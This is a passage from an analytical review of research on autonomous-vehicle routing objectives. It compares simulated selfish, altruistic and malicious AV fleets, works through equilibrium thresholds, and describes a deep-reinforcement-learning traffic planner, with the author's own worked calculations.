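As an invented example, suppose that the junction can handle 15 cars a minute and that 12 a minute arrive from Routes 0 and 1. Three cars a minute from Route 2 fit in without causing a queue. If a fourth arrives every minute, only 11 of the 12 others get through, and the queue grows by one car a minute. After 15 minutes, 15 cars are waiting, and drivers on Routes 0 and 1 have lost about 112 minutes in total. Each of the 15 additional cars on Route 2 added about 7.5 minutes to that total on average. If the junction had had spare capacity, an additional car would have caused almost no delay.

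A vehicle can detect a delay of 7.5 minutes, even in an average over 137 drivers. By the calculation above, a malicious AV would need only about 20 trips on each route. The effect also gets easier to detect as more malicious AVs take Route 2, because each car does more damage once a queue exists. When altruistic AVs leave Route 2, the queue disappears and the effect becomes harder to detect, because the choices of the remaining ones then make little difference to anyone. This could explain why malicious AVs learned to do harm while altruistic AVs learned little beyond avoiding it, but Akman and colleagues did not measure the effect of single vehicles.

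Malicious AVs don't always sacrifice their own travel time. In the RouteRL paper, Akman and colleagues replaced 40 of 100 drivers in part of Cologne with malicious AVs. Human trips became longer, as in Csömör, but the AVs arrived sooner. That experiment used a different street layout and different training methods, and either could explain the difference from Csömör. In a town where the quickest route also has priority, a malicious AV and a selfish one might behave so similarly that an observer would struggle to tell them apart.

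### Why the harm grew when humans could respond

Malicious AVs delayed human drivers more in the Adapt phase than in the Shock phase, even though drivers' habits were frozen in Shock and they could learn to leave congested routes in Adapt. The AVs also began to favour Route 1 in Adapt.

There are at least three possible reasons. First, a driver who leaves a blocked road moves the congestion somewhere else, and route changes that make sense for each driver can increase the average travel time. Second, the AVs react faster than human drivers. They choose after seeing which routes humans took in the previous five minutes, whereas a human driver's memory takes weeks to adjust, so the AVs could follow the humans from one route to another. Third, the humans' route changes may have helped the AVs learn. By the end of Shock the AVs had almost stopped trying new routes, and a change in human traffic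 gave them situations they hadn't met for years.

The AVs also had another 2,000 days of practice in this phase. The study did not repeat those days with human drivers who did not adapt, so it is unclear how much of the additional harm came from the extra practice alone. Even so, experiments in which humans never adapt may understate the harm malicious routing can do, at least in a town like this one.

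### Who was affected

The averages for the whole town hide large differences between the four origin–destination pairs. Under malicious AVs, human drivers' trips took much longer on some pairs, while on others they showed no noticeable change or even became faster. If the entire 5.43% average increase had fallen on a quarter of the human drivers, their trips would have taken about 22% longer. The effects of the other objectives also differed between pairs. For the two pairs that start from the first origin, results also varied widely between the three runs, so the figures for individual pairs are less certain than the averages.

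Travel times on the pair with Routes 0, 1 and 2 also became more or less predictable. Times generally spread out when human drivers moved to Route 2 and drew closer together when they moved to Route 1. By the end of Shock, self-interested AVs had brought human drivers' times closer together. These comparisons use only the final day of each phase, which may have been unusual.

Some human drivers also gave up their preferred route. Average travel time doesn't capture this directly. A driver who moves from a quick road to a slow one can lose several minutes a day even if the town's average falls, as it did with selfish AVs in Csömör.

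### What the learning curves show

Akman and colleagues also tracked the loss of each AV's network, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. The loss generally fell under all six objectives, which they take as a sign of effective learning. Altruistic, collaborative and social AVs had the smoothest loss curves and ended below 1. The selfish AVs' curve was noisier but also ended below 1. The malicious AVs' loss stayed near 1 almost from the start, and the competitive AVs' loss was the least stable.

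A low loss is weak evidence of good driving, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. Take an AV that has learned nothing about its routes and always predicts its average reward. If its own travel time varies with a standard deviation of one minute, as before, its loss depends mostly on how heavily its reward weights that time:

| Objective | Approximate loss without any knowledge of the routes |
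| --- | --- |
| Competitive | 4 |
| Selfish | 1 |
| Collaborative, social | 0.25 |
| Altruistic | 0.005 |

This is close to the order in which the real curves went from unstable to smooth. Akman and colleagues attribute the unstable competitive curve to the complexity of the task, but the doubled weight on the AV's own time would also produce at least some of that instability. The altruistic AVs could predict their reward very well because their own choices hardly affected it.

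The malicious curve doesn't fit this pattern. If the 137 drivers varied independently, their average should be almost as easy to predict as the altruistic one, but the loss stayed near 1. The human average must have changed a lot from day to day in ways the AVs couldn't predict. Queues that form only on some days would have this effect.

The rewards themselves are more informative. The altruistic reward improved the least steadily of the six, and the malicious one also made little progress until humans began to adapt. The other four improved clearly. The competitive reward improved fastest, although its doubled weight again exaggerates the slope. At the start of Shock, 99% of the AVs' choices were random, so some improvement comes from making fewer random choices. A reward that hardly improves from there suggests that the AVs are still choosing nearly at random, and the altruistic AVs' spread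 over the three routes also looks nearly random.

In most experiments, the loss fell further and became steadier when humans started learning again. Akman and colleagues found this surprising, since more learners should make traffic harder to predict. One possible reason is that by then each AV took nearly the same route every day. A network can accurately predict the result of taking that route without being able to compare it with the alternatives.

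### Would any steadier driver have gained as much?

Selfish AVs saved 4.57% of travel time. They replaced simulated humans who often choose a slower road at random, and a vehicle could travel faster than those humans just by being consistent, so the saving doesn't necessarily show that the AVs learned to route well.

How often the human drivers err depends on the logit parameter β, which ranges from −0.8 to −0.2, and on whether travel times are in minutes or seconds. The Csömör paper doesn't give the unit. Sample records in COeXISTENCE's *RouteRL Quickstart* list travel times such as 3.483333 and 0.933333, which are 209 and 56 seconds converted to minutes, and the human drivers' estimates are in minutes too. RouteRL grew out of the software used for Csömör, so that software probably also used minutes for both.

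The loss curves also suggest that travel times are in minutes. A loss below 1 for selfish AVs would then mean a typical error of less than a minute, which is plausible. It is less plausible that times are in seconds, because each AV would typically be predicting its travel time to within a second in traffic with 1,199 other cars.

With times in minutes, the humans are quite random. Suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 13 minutes:

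| β | Chance of choosing the quickest route | Average time lost per trip | Saving from always choosing the quickest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 42% | 62 seconds | 9.4% |
| −0.5 | 55% | 42 seconds | 6.5% |
| −0.8 | 65% | 28 seconds | 4.5% |
| −1.5 | 81% | 12 seconds | 2.0% |

The first three rows cover the range in Csömör. The last is the default that COeXISTENCE lists for RouteRL, whose standard human model also differs in other ways. The route times are invented, and the savings are for one driver who switches while everyone else keeps their usual route. When 377 vehicles switch, the quickest route gets congested and the saving shrinks. Even so, the selfish AVs' 4.57% saving is no more than a vehicle might get by always taking the route that is usually quickest, without a neural network or any information about the day's traffic.

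If times were in seconds, a driver with three routes and a β of −0.2 would lose at most 2.3 seconds per trip to random choices, far too little to explain the AVs' advantage.

The improvement in overall traffic fits the same explanation. Total travel time fell by 0.96% when selfish AVs took over almost a third of the trips, although selfish drivers have no reason to reduce it. Replacing people who sometimes choose a long route at random could reduce total travel time without any coordination. In a different network it could increase total travel time, as in the two-road city, where random choices lower the average.

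To test whether the AVs saved time by learning or just by choosing routes consistently, the experiment could be rerun with 377 vehicles that always take the route that was fastest on average before the AVs arrived. If these vehicles also saved about 4.5%, deep Q-learning would have contributed little to the result. Making the simulated humans less random would be another test, since any advantage that comes from their mistakes should shrink as they make fewer of them.

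## A centrally controlled fleet choosing between two routes

The altruistic AVs in Csömör made traffic slower, but that experiment doesn't show whether the objective was bad or the AVs failed to learn it. Jamróz and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out learning. In their study of the two-road city, one operator controls all the AVs and calculates each morning how many to send by each road. The operator knows the travel-time formulas and predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each road that day. The results therefore show how an objective affects traffic when a fleet carries it out well. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*.

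### The operator's calculation

The simulation covers 400 days and, by default, 1,000 drivers. All the drivers are human for the first 200 days. Then a fleet replaces a chosen share of them, and traffic has 100 days to settle. Jamróz and colleagues compare travel times over the last 100 days with those over days 101 to 200. The human drivers keep learning throughout, so the results include their response to the fleet.

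Each day, the operator picks the number of fleet cars on A that minimises

Φ = λ_AV T_AV + λ_H T_H

T_AV is the fleet's total travel time that day, T_H is the human drivers' total, and the two weights define the objective. A fleet of 100 cars has only 101 possible splits, so the best one is easy to find.

| Objective | Name in the study | λ_AV | λ_H | What the operator tries to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
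| Selfish | Selfish | 1 | 0 | Shorten the fleet's trips |
| System | Social | 1 | 1 | Shorten everyone's trips |
| Human-favouring | Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Shorten human drivers' trips |
| Malicious | Malicious | 0 | −1 | Lengthen human drivers' trips |
| Disruptive | Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Lengthen human drivers' trips at a limited cost to the fleet |

In their Csömör study, Akman and colleagues call the system objective "altruistic", and the AVs they call "social" are nearly selfish. None of their six objectives favours only human drivers.

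Unlike a selfish AV in Csömör, which considers only its own trip, a selfish operator considers the fleet's total travel time and will send some cars by the slower road if that saves the rest of the fleet more time than those cars lose.

The disruptive operator accepts up to nine minutes of extra fleet time for each minute of delay to a human driver. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, a later paper on the theory, Jamróz and Kucharski (2025) use weights of 1 and −1 for a "disruptive" fleet, so that operator accepts up to one minute of extra fleet time for each minute of delay.

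### One day with a fleet of 100

The formulas are simple enough to calculate a day's travel times by hand. The examples below are calculated this way, not taken from the simulation, and they leave out the random 10% of human choices.

Before the fleet arrives, about 670 of the 1,000 drivers take A, and the mean trip takes about 15.2 minutes. Now 100 drivers become a selfish fleet, and the operator sends them all by A. The other 900 split as before, with 603 on A and 297 on B. Road A carries 703 cars in total, so the travel times are:

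- Road A: 5(1 + (703/500)²) = 14.9 minutes
- Road B: 15(1 + (297/800)²) = 17.1 minutes

The fleet's trips take 14.9 minutes, 16 seconds less than the earlier average. The human drivers average 0.67 × 14.9 + 0.33 × 17.1 = 15.6 minutes, 27 seconds more than before. Only about 33 cars have changed roads, since the other 67 in the fleet would have taken A anyway. This change saves the fleet 27 minutes in total but adds about 400 minutes to the human drivers' combined travel time.

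The exact optimum for the fleet is 93 cars on A and 7 on B, but this saves only about one more second per car. If sending the whole fleet by A counts as the selfish choice, the five objectives lead to just two decisions on this day:

| Fleet's road | Objectives | Fleet (minutes) | Humans (minutes) | Everyone (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Selfish, malicious, disruptive | 14.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
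| B | System, human-favouring | 18.7 | 14.4 | 14.8 |

The simulation has the same pattern. At small AV shares, the malicious and disruptive fleets behave much like the selfish one.

Road A has become slower, so some human drivers then move to B. By the logit formula, traffic settles with about 65% of human drivers on A. The fleet's trips now take 14.3 minutes and the humans' 15.4, so the fleet saves 50 seconds and the humans lose 14. If human habits were frozen on these two roads, a small selfish fleet would do roughly twice as much harm. In Csömör, by contrast, malicious AVs did more harm once humans could respond.

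### Selfish fleets of different sizes

In the simulation, a selfish fleet lengthens human drivers' travel times when it is small and shortens them when it is large. Jamróz and colleagues report that the effect reverses at an AV share of around 25%. They present most of their results as charts, so the table below gives values calculated from their formulas for several fleet sizes. The calculations assume that human drivers have fully adapted and make no random choices.

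| AV share | Fleet on A | Humans on A | Fleet (minutes) | Humans (minutes) | Everyone (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 67% | – | 15.16 | 15.16 |
| 10% | 100% | 65% | 14.32 | 15.39 | 15.29 |
| 25% | 69% | 67% | 15.12 | 15.20 | 15.18 |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 15.25 | 14.75 | 15.00 |
| 75% | 58% | 75% | 15.10 | 14.19 | 14.87 |
| 100% | 60% | – | 14.82 | – | 14.82 |

The congestion a large fleet causes slows its own cars. If 300 fleet cars are already on A, one more slows all of them, so the operator sends many cars by B. That frees space on A, and human drivers move into it. If every car belongs to the fleet, the fleet's total travel time is everyone's total, so selfish routing produces the system optimum.

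Jamróz and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how large selfish fleets' own travel times change. In their discussion, they say that both groups gain above the tipping point, with human drivers gaining more. In their list of results, they say that larger selfish fleets have longer trips than the drivers they replaced. The accounts may differ because the fleet's calculated gain or loss is tiny. At a 50% share, the fleet's trips are about 5 seconds longer, while human drivers save 25 seconds. At 75%, the fleet saves 4 seconds per trip and human drivers save almost a minute.

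This gain for human drivers depends on the operator being short-sighted. Each day, the operator treats human drivers' choices as fixed and ignores how its routing will affect them the next day. Jamróz and Kucharski call this *myopic* routing and compare it with *Stackelberg* routing, in which the operator works out how people will eventually adapt to a split before committing to it.

At a 50% share, by the same formulas, an operator who planned for human adaptation would send about 68% of the fleet by A instead of 59%. The fleet's trips would take 15.16 minutes instead of 15.25, and the humans' would take 15.21 instead of 14.75. The operator would save only 5 seconds per trip, but human drivers would lose 3 seconds instead of gaining 25. Jamróz and Kucharski leave open whether Stackelberg routing does better on average. The best commitment is easy to compute for two roads, but they note that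 it is hard to compute on general networks.

The result also depends heavily on central control. If each of the 500 AVs took whichever road was quicker for it, like the selfish AVs in Csömör, all 500 would choose A, and travel time on both roads would be 16.3 to 16.4 minutes. Everyone's trip would be more than a minute longer than before the AVs arrived, whereas a coordinated selfish fleet of the same size shortens the average trip. A selfish fleet run by one company can therefore help human drivers even when the same number of privately owned selfish AVs would not.

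### Efficiency and equity

Jamróz and colleagues use two measures for the whole city. The *optimality gap* is the mean travel time minus the lowest possible mean (about 14.8 minutes here). The *equity gap* is the standard deviation of all drivers' travel times on a given day. It is zero if all trips take equally long.

On these roads, the two gaps tend to move in opposite directions. The formulas give these values:

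| Traffic | Optimality gap (minutes) | Equity gap (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact user equilibrium | 1.6 | 0 |
| Human drivers before the fleet | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% selfish fleet | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| System optimum | 0 | 3.3 |

In the simulation, a large enough system fleet closes the optimality gap completely but creates a considerable equity gap. The required AV share is about 25% according to the formulas. Almost the whole fleet must then use route B, which takes 18.8 minutes, while human drivers average 13.5. Each human driver saves more than a minute and a half, and each fleet member loses more than three and a half minutes.

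A larger system fleet can spread this burden, because fewer human drivers are left to fill road A, so more fleet cars can use it. At a 50% share, the fleet averages 16.1 minutes. At a share of about 80%, its average travel time matches that of the drivers it replaced. This agrees with the simulation, where both groups gain only at very large shares.

The human-favouring objective is much more wasteful. At a 50% share, the operator sends all 500 cars by B, where their trips take almost 22 minutes, while human drivers average just over 10. People probably wouldn't pay for a service that works like this. The mean for everyone rises to 16.0 minutes, which is worse than without a fleet, and the equity gap reaches 6.2 minutes. Jamróz and colleagues put this fleet on A in one caption, but their main text puts it on the slower road, B, which agrees with the formulas.

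The equity gap covers a single day, so it doesn't show whether the same drivers are worse off every day. It would not change if fleet cars took turns on B. Many of the human drivers on B also like that road, so Jamróz and colleagues calculate a perceived travel time that includes each driver's fixed taste for the road they take. The fleet changes perceived times in much the same way as actual ones.

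A fleet that minimises everyone's travel time does shorten the average trip on two roads, so the objective can work. This fits the explanation that the altruistic AVs in Csömör never learned to pursue their objective, although the street layouts are too different for a direct comparison.

Jamróz and colleagues list collective decisions among the fleet's advantages and think the whole system can hardly be improved if every vehicle decides independently. A theorem in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for the system objective. If travel times are convex, meaning that each additional car adds at least as much time as the one before, independent AVs that minimise total travel time have the same equilibrium as a centrally controlled fleet. The two-road formulas meet this condition. But the theorem covers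 only the equilibrium, which independent vehicles may not reach by learning.

### Oscillation under a malicious fleet

A large malicious fleet can keep traffic from settling. Because travel time on each road rises more and more steeply as cars are added, the operator always does the most damage by putting the whole fleet on one road.

This makes the fleet's choice very sensitive to small changes. Jamróz and Kucharski describe two identical roads with 25 human drivers on each and a fleet of 50. The two roads are equally good targets, and the slightest shift of human drivers towards one of them sends the whole fleet there.

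In the two-road city, A is the better target as long as enough people use it. By the formulas, a malicious fleet stays there until it makes up nearly half of all traffic. At a share of 50%, so many human drivers have left A that B becomes the better target:

| Malicious fleet of 500 | Road A (minutes) | Road B (minutes) | Human average (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On A, after humans adapt | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
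| On B, the next day | 6.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |

After the switch, human drivers on B take 12 minutes longer than the day before. As they update their travel-time estimates, they gradually move to A. Once enough of them have moved, the fleet follows, and the cycle starts again. In the simulation, average travel times under large malicious and disruptive fleets form two peaks, which Jamróz and colleagues take as confirmation of this cycle. Trips become longer for everyone, including the fleet.

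The operator gains by switching its cars between the routes, because people would adapt to a fixed split. In their example with two identical roads, Jamróz and Kucharski conclude that any constant assignment does much less damage than an alternating one. Human drivers need many days to adjust, while the fleet can change roads overnight. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) examines how the resulting uncertainty could benefit a company that wants drivers to give up their own cars and join its fleet.

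Jamróz and Kucharski prove that, under mild conditions, a city that knows a fleet's size and objective can use total traffic to work out how many fleet cars are on each road. The proof applies when the objective puts more weight on the fleet's time than on human drivers' time, as it does for the selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets.

The method fails for a system fleet, which sends its vehicles wherever the human drivers fall short of the optimal assignment, so many different human splits produce the same total traffic. The method also requires knowing the fleet's objective. This is a serious limitation, because a small malicious fleet and a small selfish one can take the same road, and their route choice then doesn't show which objective they have.

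### Human tastes and the amount of traffic

The results also depend on how strongly human drivers' tastes influence their choices. Jamróz and colleagues kept the fleet selfish and varied the spread β from 0.01 to 1,000. A larger β makes choices look more random.

The fleet gains most when the spread is large, especially if the fleet is small. In the extreme case, human drivers split evenly, so A takes 10 minutes, B takes 20.9 and the average is 15.4. If a fleet of 100 vehicles takes A, its trip lasts about 11 minutes and the human average barely changes. The fleet gains because it always takes the faster road, which many human drivers don't take.

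With almost no spread, a small fleet gains nothing. If its cars move to A, the same number of human drivers move to B, and every trip still takes about 16.4 minutes. A large fleet can shorten trips for both groups. At a 50% share, all the human drivers use A and take about 15.1 minutes, while the fleet averages 16.2 minutes. This is the clearest case of a selfish fleet helping everyone, but it depends on human drivers responding precisely to travel times.

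The shape of the taste distribution seems to matter less. In a shorter version from January 2025, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues note that normally distributed tastes give similar results.

They also varied the number of drivers from 250 to 2,600. The default of 1,000 is 77% of the two roads' combined capacity, which they consider moderate.

- **Light traffic:** A selfish fleet gains considerably, and human drivers lose a little more as the fleet grows. With 250 drivers, A takes about 6 minutes and B takes 15, but 14% of people still choose B. A fleet of 25 on A saves about 1.2 minutes per trip compared with the human average of 7.2.
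- **Moderate traffic:** The text of the preprint has the fleet doing better than human drivers, while a caption has it doing worse. The formulas support the caption for large fleets at the default traffic level, where human drivers have the shorter trips.
- **Very heavy traffic:** The fleet makes little difference. With 2,600 drivers, both roads take about 46 minutes, and even a perfect assignment of every car would shorten the average trip by only about 10 seconds.

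The last result shows a limit to what better routing can achieve. A fleet can exploit or relieve one road only if the two routes differ, and when both are badly overloaded, neither is a better choice for any vehicle.

### Would real cities be easier to exploit?

Jamróz and colleagues ran the main experiment ten more times for selected AV shares and report that their main findings were statistically significant (p < 0.001). With ten runs, a difference must be about 1.5 times its standard deviation between runs to reach that level. Averages over hundreds of drivers and 100 days vary little between runs, so even a difference of a few seconds could be significant. The findings are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't measure how closely the model resembles a real city.

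The runs may also have been too short for human drivers to adapt fully. A driver who prefers A takes B only about one day in 20, at random. In the 100 days allowed for settling, the driver therefore takes B about five times, after which a third of the driver's estimate for B still comes from before the fleet arrived. This matters little for a small selfish fleet, which changes travel times only slightly, but it could matter more for large fleets.

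Jamróz and colleagues argue that fleets would find real cities easier to exploit than their model, for three reasons:

1. Real networks offer many more routes, including some that people never consider. Cities also have bottlenecks such as bridges, where the choice may come down to a few alternatives much like A and B.
2. Real traffic fluctuates, which gives a fleet more opportunities to find a faster route.
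3. Real drivers are more varied than the simulated ones and further from equilibrium, and the fleet gains most from drivers like that.

Each of these could also make the operator's task harder. More routes mean more ways to divide a fleet, and the AVs in Csömör had trouble with some objectives even with only three routes each. Fluctuating traffic is harder to predict. Varied drivers leave more time to be saved, but the operator has to know which roads they will take. People with good navigation apps may also behave more like the simulated drivers who varied little, and a small fleet gains almost nothing from those. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may have better information than the simulated ones, and that real fleets will know travel times less precisely and will probably have to learn.

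Jamróz and Kucharski call the assumption of perfect prediction "hardly fully realistic" but defend it as a reasonable approximation where people take many days to change their habits. An operator could then use yesterday's traffic as the forecast. A small selfish fleet needs only a rough forecast. On the day worked out above, the fleet does better sending all 100 cars by A than by B unless more than about 685 of the 900 human drivers take A, and the expected number is 603. Small selfish fleets can therefore do harm in this model without perfect prediction, as long as some people leave a fast road unused.

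## Vehicles routed to reduce total travel time: equilibrium theory and a trained planner

The fleet in the previous section shortened the average trip when it pursued the system objective, but the human drivers around it had fixed preferences and made some random choices. If human drivers always take the quicker road, the same objective has no effect until AVs make up about a quarter of the traffic. Equilibrium theory explains why, and it also shows that the objective makes the average trip longer on some road networks.

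### Two thresholds on two roads

The figures in this paragraph are hand calculations from the two-road city's travel-time formulas, not results from any of the studies. At user equilibrium, 755 of the 1,000 drivers take A, 245 take B, and every trip takes 16.4 minutes. Suppose one driver on A becomes an AV that minimises everyone's total travel time. It delays the other drivers by almost 23 minutes in total on A but by less than 3 on B, so it moves to B. Road A is now slightly faster than B, so one human driver moves from B to A. The roads again carry 755 and 245 cars, and nobody's travel time has changed.

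This repeats with each further AV until no human drivers are left on B, at 245 AVs (24.5% of the traffic). From then on, nobody replaces an AV that leaves A, so A gets faster. At 403 AVs (40.3%), A carries 597 cars and B carries 403, which is the system optimum. Any further AVs stay on A.

| AV share | Cars on A | Cars on B | Humans (minutes) | AVs (minutes) | Everyone (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
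| 0% | 755 | 245 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
| 10% | 755 | 245 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 24.5% | 755 | 245 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 30% | 700 | 300 | 14.8 | 17.1 | 15.5 |
| 40.3% | 597 | 403 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| 63% | 597 | 403 | 12.1 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| 100% | 597 | 403 | – | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Between 24.5% and 63%, the AVs are worse off on average than before, while human drivers gain up to 4 minutes each.

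The lower threshold is close to the 25% at which a selfish fleet stopped harming human drivers in the two-road simulation, but this is a coincidence because the fleet's objective and the human drivers were both different. The simulation's human drivers chose routes less precisely, and a system fleet needed only about 25% of the traffic to reach the optimum there because many people preferred B and stayed on it.

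The lower threshold exists only because human drivers change their routes in response to the AVs. If they kept their usual routes, replacing a random 10% of drivers with AVs would cut the average trip from 16.4 to about 15.3 minutes, almost three quarters of the possible saving. An experiment that holds human drivers' routes fixed can therefore show a large benefit that would disappear once people adjusted.

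Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, study the lower threshold for networks in general, meaning how much traffic a central controller needs before total travel time falls below its level at the selfish equilibrium. Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, calculate the upper threshold for six standard models of real road networks.

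Their method finds the largest number of drivers who can choose routes selfishly while traffic stays at the system optimum. A selfish driver will stay on a route only if no other is quicker, and the route must also be one that can be used at the optimum. A linear program calculates how many drivers fit on such routes, and a planner has to control the rest. In the two-road example, only the 597 drivers on A at the optimum would stay on their road, so the planner again has to control the other 40.3%.

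| Network | Controlled share needed | Cut in total travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sioux Falls | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago (regional) | 53.3% | 5.1% |

These shares are minimums, because the calculation also chooses which trips to control. A random selection of drivers would usually have to be larger. With fewer controlled vehicles than the threshold, finding the best routes for them is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The last column shows that even perfect routing of every car reduces total travel time by only 2% to 5% in these models.

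### The cost an altruistic vehicle responds to

In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei analyse the general game between selfish human drivers and "altruistic" AVs, which minimise total travel time. They treat traffic as a continuous flow in which each vehicle is a negligible part. All vehicles choose their routes at the same time, and the game is at equilibrium when no vehicle can better meet its own objective by switching routes alone.

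They prove that an altruistic AV is then on the route with the lowest sum, over all its roads, of

t(f) + f t′(f)

Here t(f) is the travel time on a road with traffic f, and t′(f) is how much that time rises with each added vehicle. The second term is the delay the vehicle causes to others on the road. A human driver considers only the first term. If every driver paid a toll equal to the second, selfish choices would produce the system optimum. This classic result doesn't apply here because only the AVs respond to the second term.

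Suppose the travel time on each road is b + kfⁿ, where b is the free-flow time and k sets how quickly congestion builds up. The AV's cost is then b + (n + 1)kfⁿ, so congestion delay counts n + 1 times as much as it does for a human driver. This factor is three on the two roads, where n = 2, and five with the traditional n = 4. At the two-road equilibrium, A's 16.4 minutes consist of 5 minutes of free-flow time and 11.4 of congestion delay, so the AV's cost on A is 5 + 3 × 11.4 = 39.2 minutes. B's 16.4 minutes consist of 15 and 1.4, so the AV's cost there is 19.2 minutes.

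To find out what equilibria exist, Yi and Wei rewrite the game as a *variational inequality*. Let f* list the human and AV traffic on every road, and let c(f*) list the cost that each type of vehicle counts on each road. Then f* is an equilibrium exactly when

c(f*) · (f − f*) ≥ 0 for every possible assignment f

In other words, if the costs stayed fixed at their current values, no other way of getting everyone to their destinations would have a lower total cost. Standard theorems about such inequalities guarantee that at least one equilibrium exists, even with many origins and destinations, as long as travel times change smoothly and never fall as traffic grows.

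The total traffic on each road at equilibrium is also unique if there is one origin and one destination and every road uses the formula b + kfⁿ with the same n. The two-road city meets these conditions, so the totals in the first table are the only ones possible at equilibrium. The mix of humans and AVs on each road may not be unique. On two identical roads, any mix is an equilibrium as long as each road carries half of the cars.

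### When altruistic vehicles help and when they don't

Altruistic AVs change nothing if every route has the same free-flow time, which depends on the route's length and speed. When comparing routes, these AVs multiply the congestion on each one by the same factor, so they rank the routes as human drivers do.

Yi and Wei also show that total travel time can't rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the AVs arrived. This condition always holds on parallel roads, and on several sets of parallel roads one after another, such as a choice of bridges followed by a choice of tunnels.

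In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) prove a similar guarantee for a wider class of networks, those built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In these networks, each increase in the share of altruists lowers total travel time or leaves it unchanged. The guarantee requires that AVs and humans have the same routes available and that these include every possible route through the network. Simulated drivers in Csömör have three generated routes each and travel between four pairs of places, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

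Total travel time can rise on networks related to *Braess's paradox*, in which a new shortcut makes everyone slower because selfish drivers crowd onto it. Yi and Wei give a numerical example with two main routes, a shortcut between their midpoints, and a separate direct road. In the first version, the direct road takes 11 units of time when empty. Total travel time falls overall as the AV share rises, though it stays flat over some ranges, and the AVs start using a route that no human driver had used. The formulas give a full saving of about 6%.

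In the second version, the direct road takes 18.3 units when empty, and total travel time rises as the AV share goes from zero to about 5%. With no AVs, every trip takes 13.9 units. An AV on the best of the routes that humans use adds 18.8 units to total travel time, including the delay to others. The direct road would therefore save half a unit if human drivers kept to their routes. But some switch, and for every 100 AVs on the direct road, the shortcut gains about 22 human drivers, who cause a lot of delay there.

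A small number of AVs raises total travel time if they add more time to their own trips than they save human drivers. In the example, each AV loses 4.41 units and saves human drivers a combined 4.38, so the total rises, but never by as much as 0.1%. However, Hill and Brown cite earlier work in which the increase has no upper limit if AVs and human drivers have different routes available.

The lower threshold of the two-road city doesn't apply to every network either. Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras (2019), in *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a central fleet on the original Braess network and found that a small fleet shortened nobody's trip. Their fleet minimises its own travel time, and by their formulas it can't reduce that time by leaving the shortcut until it makes up 12.5% of the traffic. AVs with the system objective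 would reduce total travel time from the first vehicle, because all the human drivers are already on the shortcut and none can switch to it when an AV leaves. When every car belonged to the fleet, the two objectives coincided and trips were 18.9% shorter.

### One planner or many separate vehicles

The theorem that a central planner and separate altruistic AVs reach the same equilibria has a geometric explanation. When human choices are fixed and travel times are convex, total travel time is a bowl-shaped function of how the AVs divide between routes. Separate AVs are in equilibrium when no small change in that division lowers the total, which is true only at the bottom of the bowl. With other travel-time curves, the function can have several dips, and separate AVs could settle in one that isn't the lowest.

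The planner in this theorem takes human choices as given, like the myopic operator of the previous section. A planner that anticipated the human response would avoid the loss in the second Braess example. It would never need to do worse than traffic without AVs, because it could always send the AVs where human drivers would have gone.

The theorem also depends on vehicles being negligibly small. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) covers games with a finite number of players, each large enough to affect the others. Even if all the players are altruists, they can get stuck in an arrangement that isn't the best one but that no player can improve by switching alone. This can happen when delays rise linearly with traffic, if players have different options, as drivers with different destinations do. A planner could reach a better arrangement by moving several vehicles at once.

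### A planner trained by deep reinforcement learning

All these results assume that someone can calculate the right routes. Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find them in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*. To their knowledge, they were the first to use deep reinforcement learning to reduce congestion by routing AVs so that human drivers change their own routes.

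Lazar and colleagues' traffic model divides each road into cells that take one minute to cross when traffic is light. Cars move through a cell at full speed until it reaches a critical density. Above that density, the cell is congested, and the more crowded it gets, the less traffic can enter, so queues grow backwards from bottlenecks. The same traffic can therefore be stable with a short queue or a long one. Dividing the AVs among routes as in the best equilibrium won't clear an existing long queue, so Lazar and colleagues wanted a planner that reacts to current conditions.

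Every minute, the model multiplies the share of human drivers who choose each path by exp(−0.5 × estimated travel time in minutes), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If one path is a minute slower than another, its share relative to the other drops by 39% with each update. The simulated drivers in Csömör, by comparison, take weeks to adjust.

Every minute, the planner receives the number of human-driven cars and AVs in each cell and in the queue to enter the network, along with any lanes closed by accidents. It then sets the fraction of entering AVs to send along each path. It is trained to minimise the number of cars in the network, added up over time, which equals everyone's total travel time. The training signal is the change in the number of cars in the network from one minute to the next, so the planner gets feedback on its decisions almost immediately.

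The training method, *proximal policy optimisation*, makes a decision more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if the result was worse. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one unusual batch of traffic can't ruin it. The network has two layers of 256 units, and each training run covers 40 million simulated minutes, or about 76 years. Training took between 10 and 253 hours, but the finished planner makes a decision in under a millisecond.

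Lazar and colleagues tested it on three kinds of network, mostly with 60% AVs:

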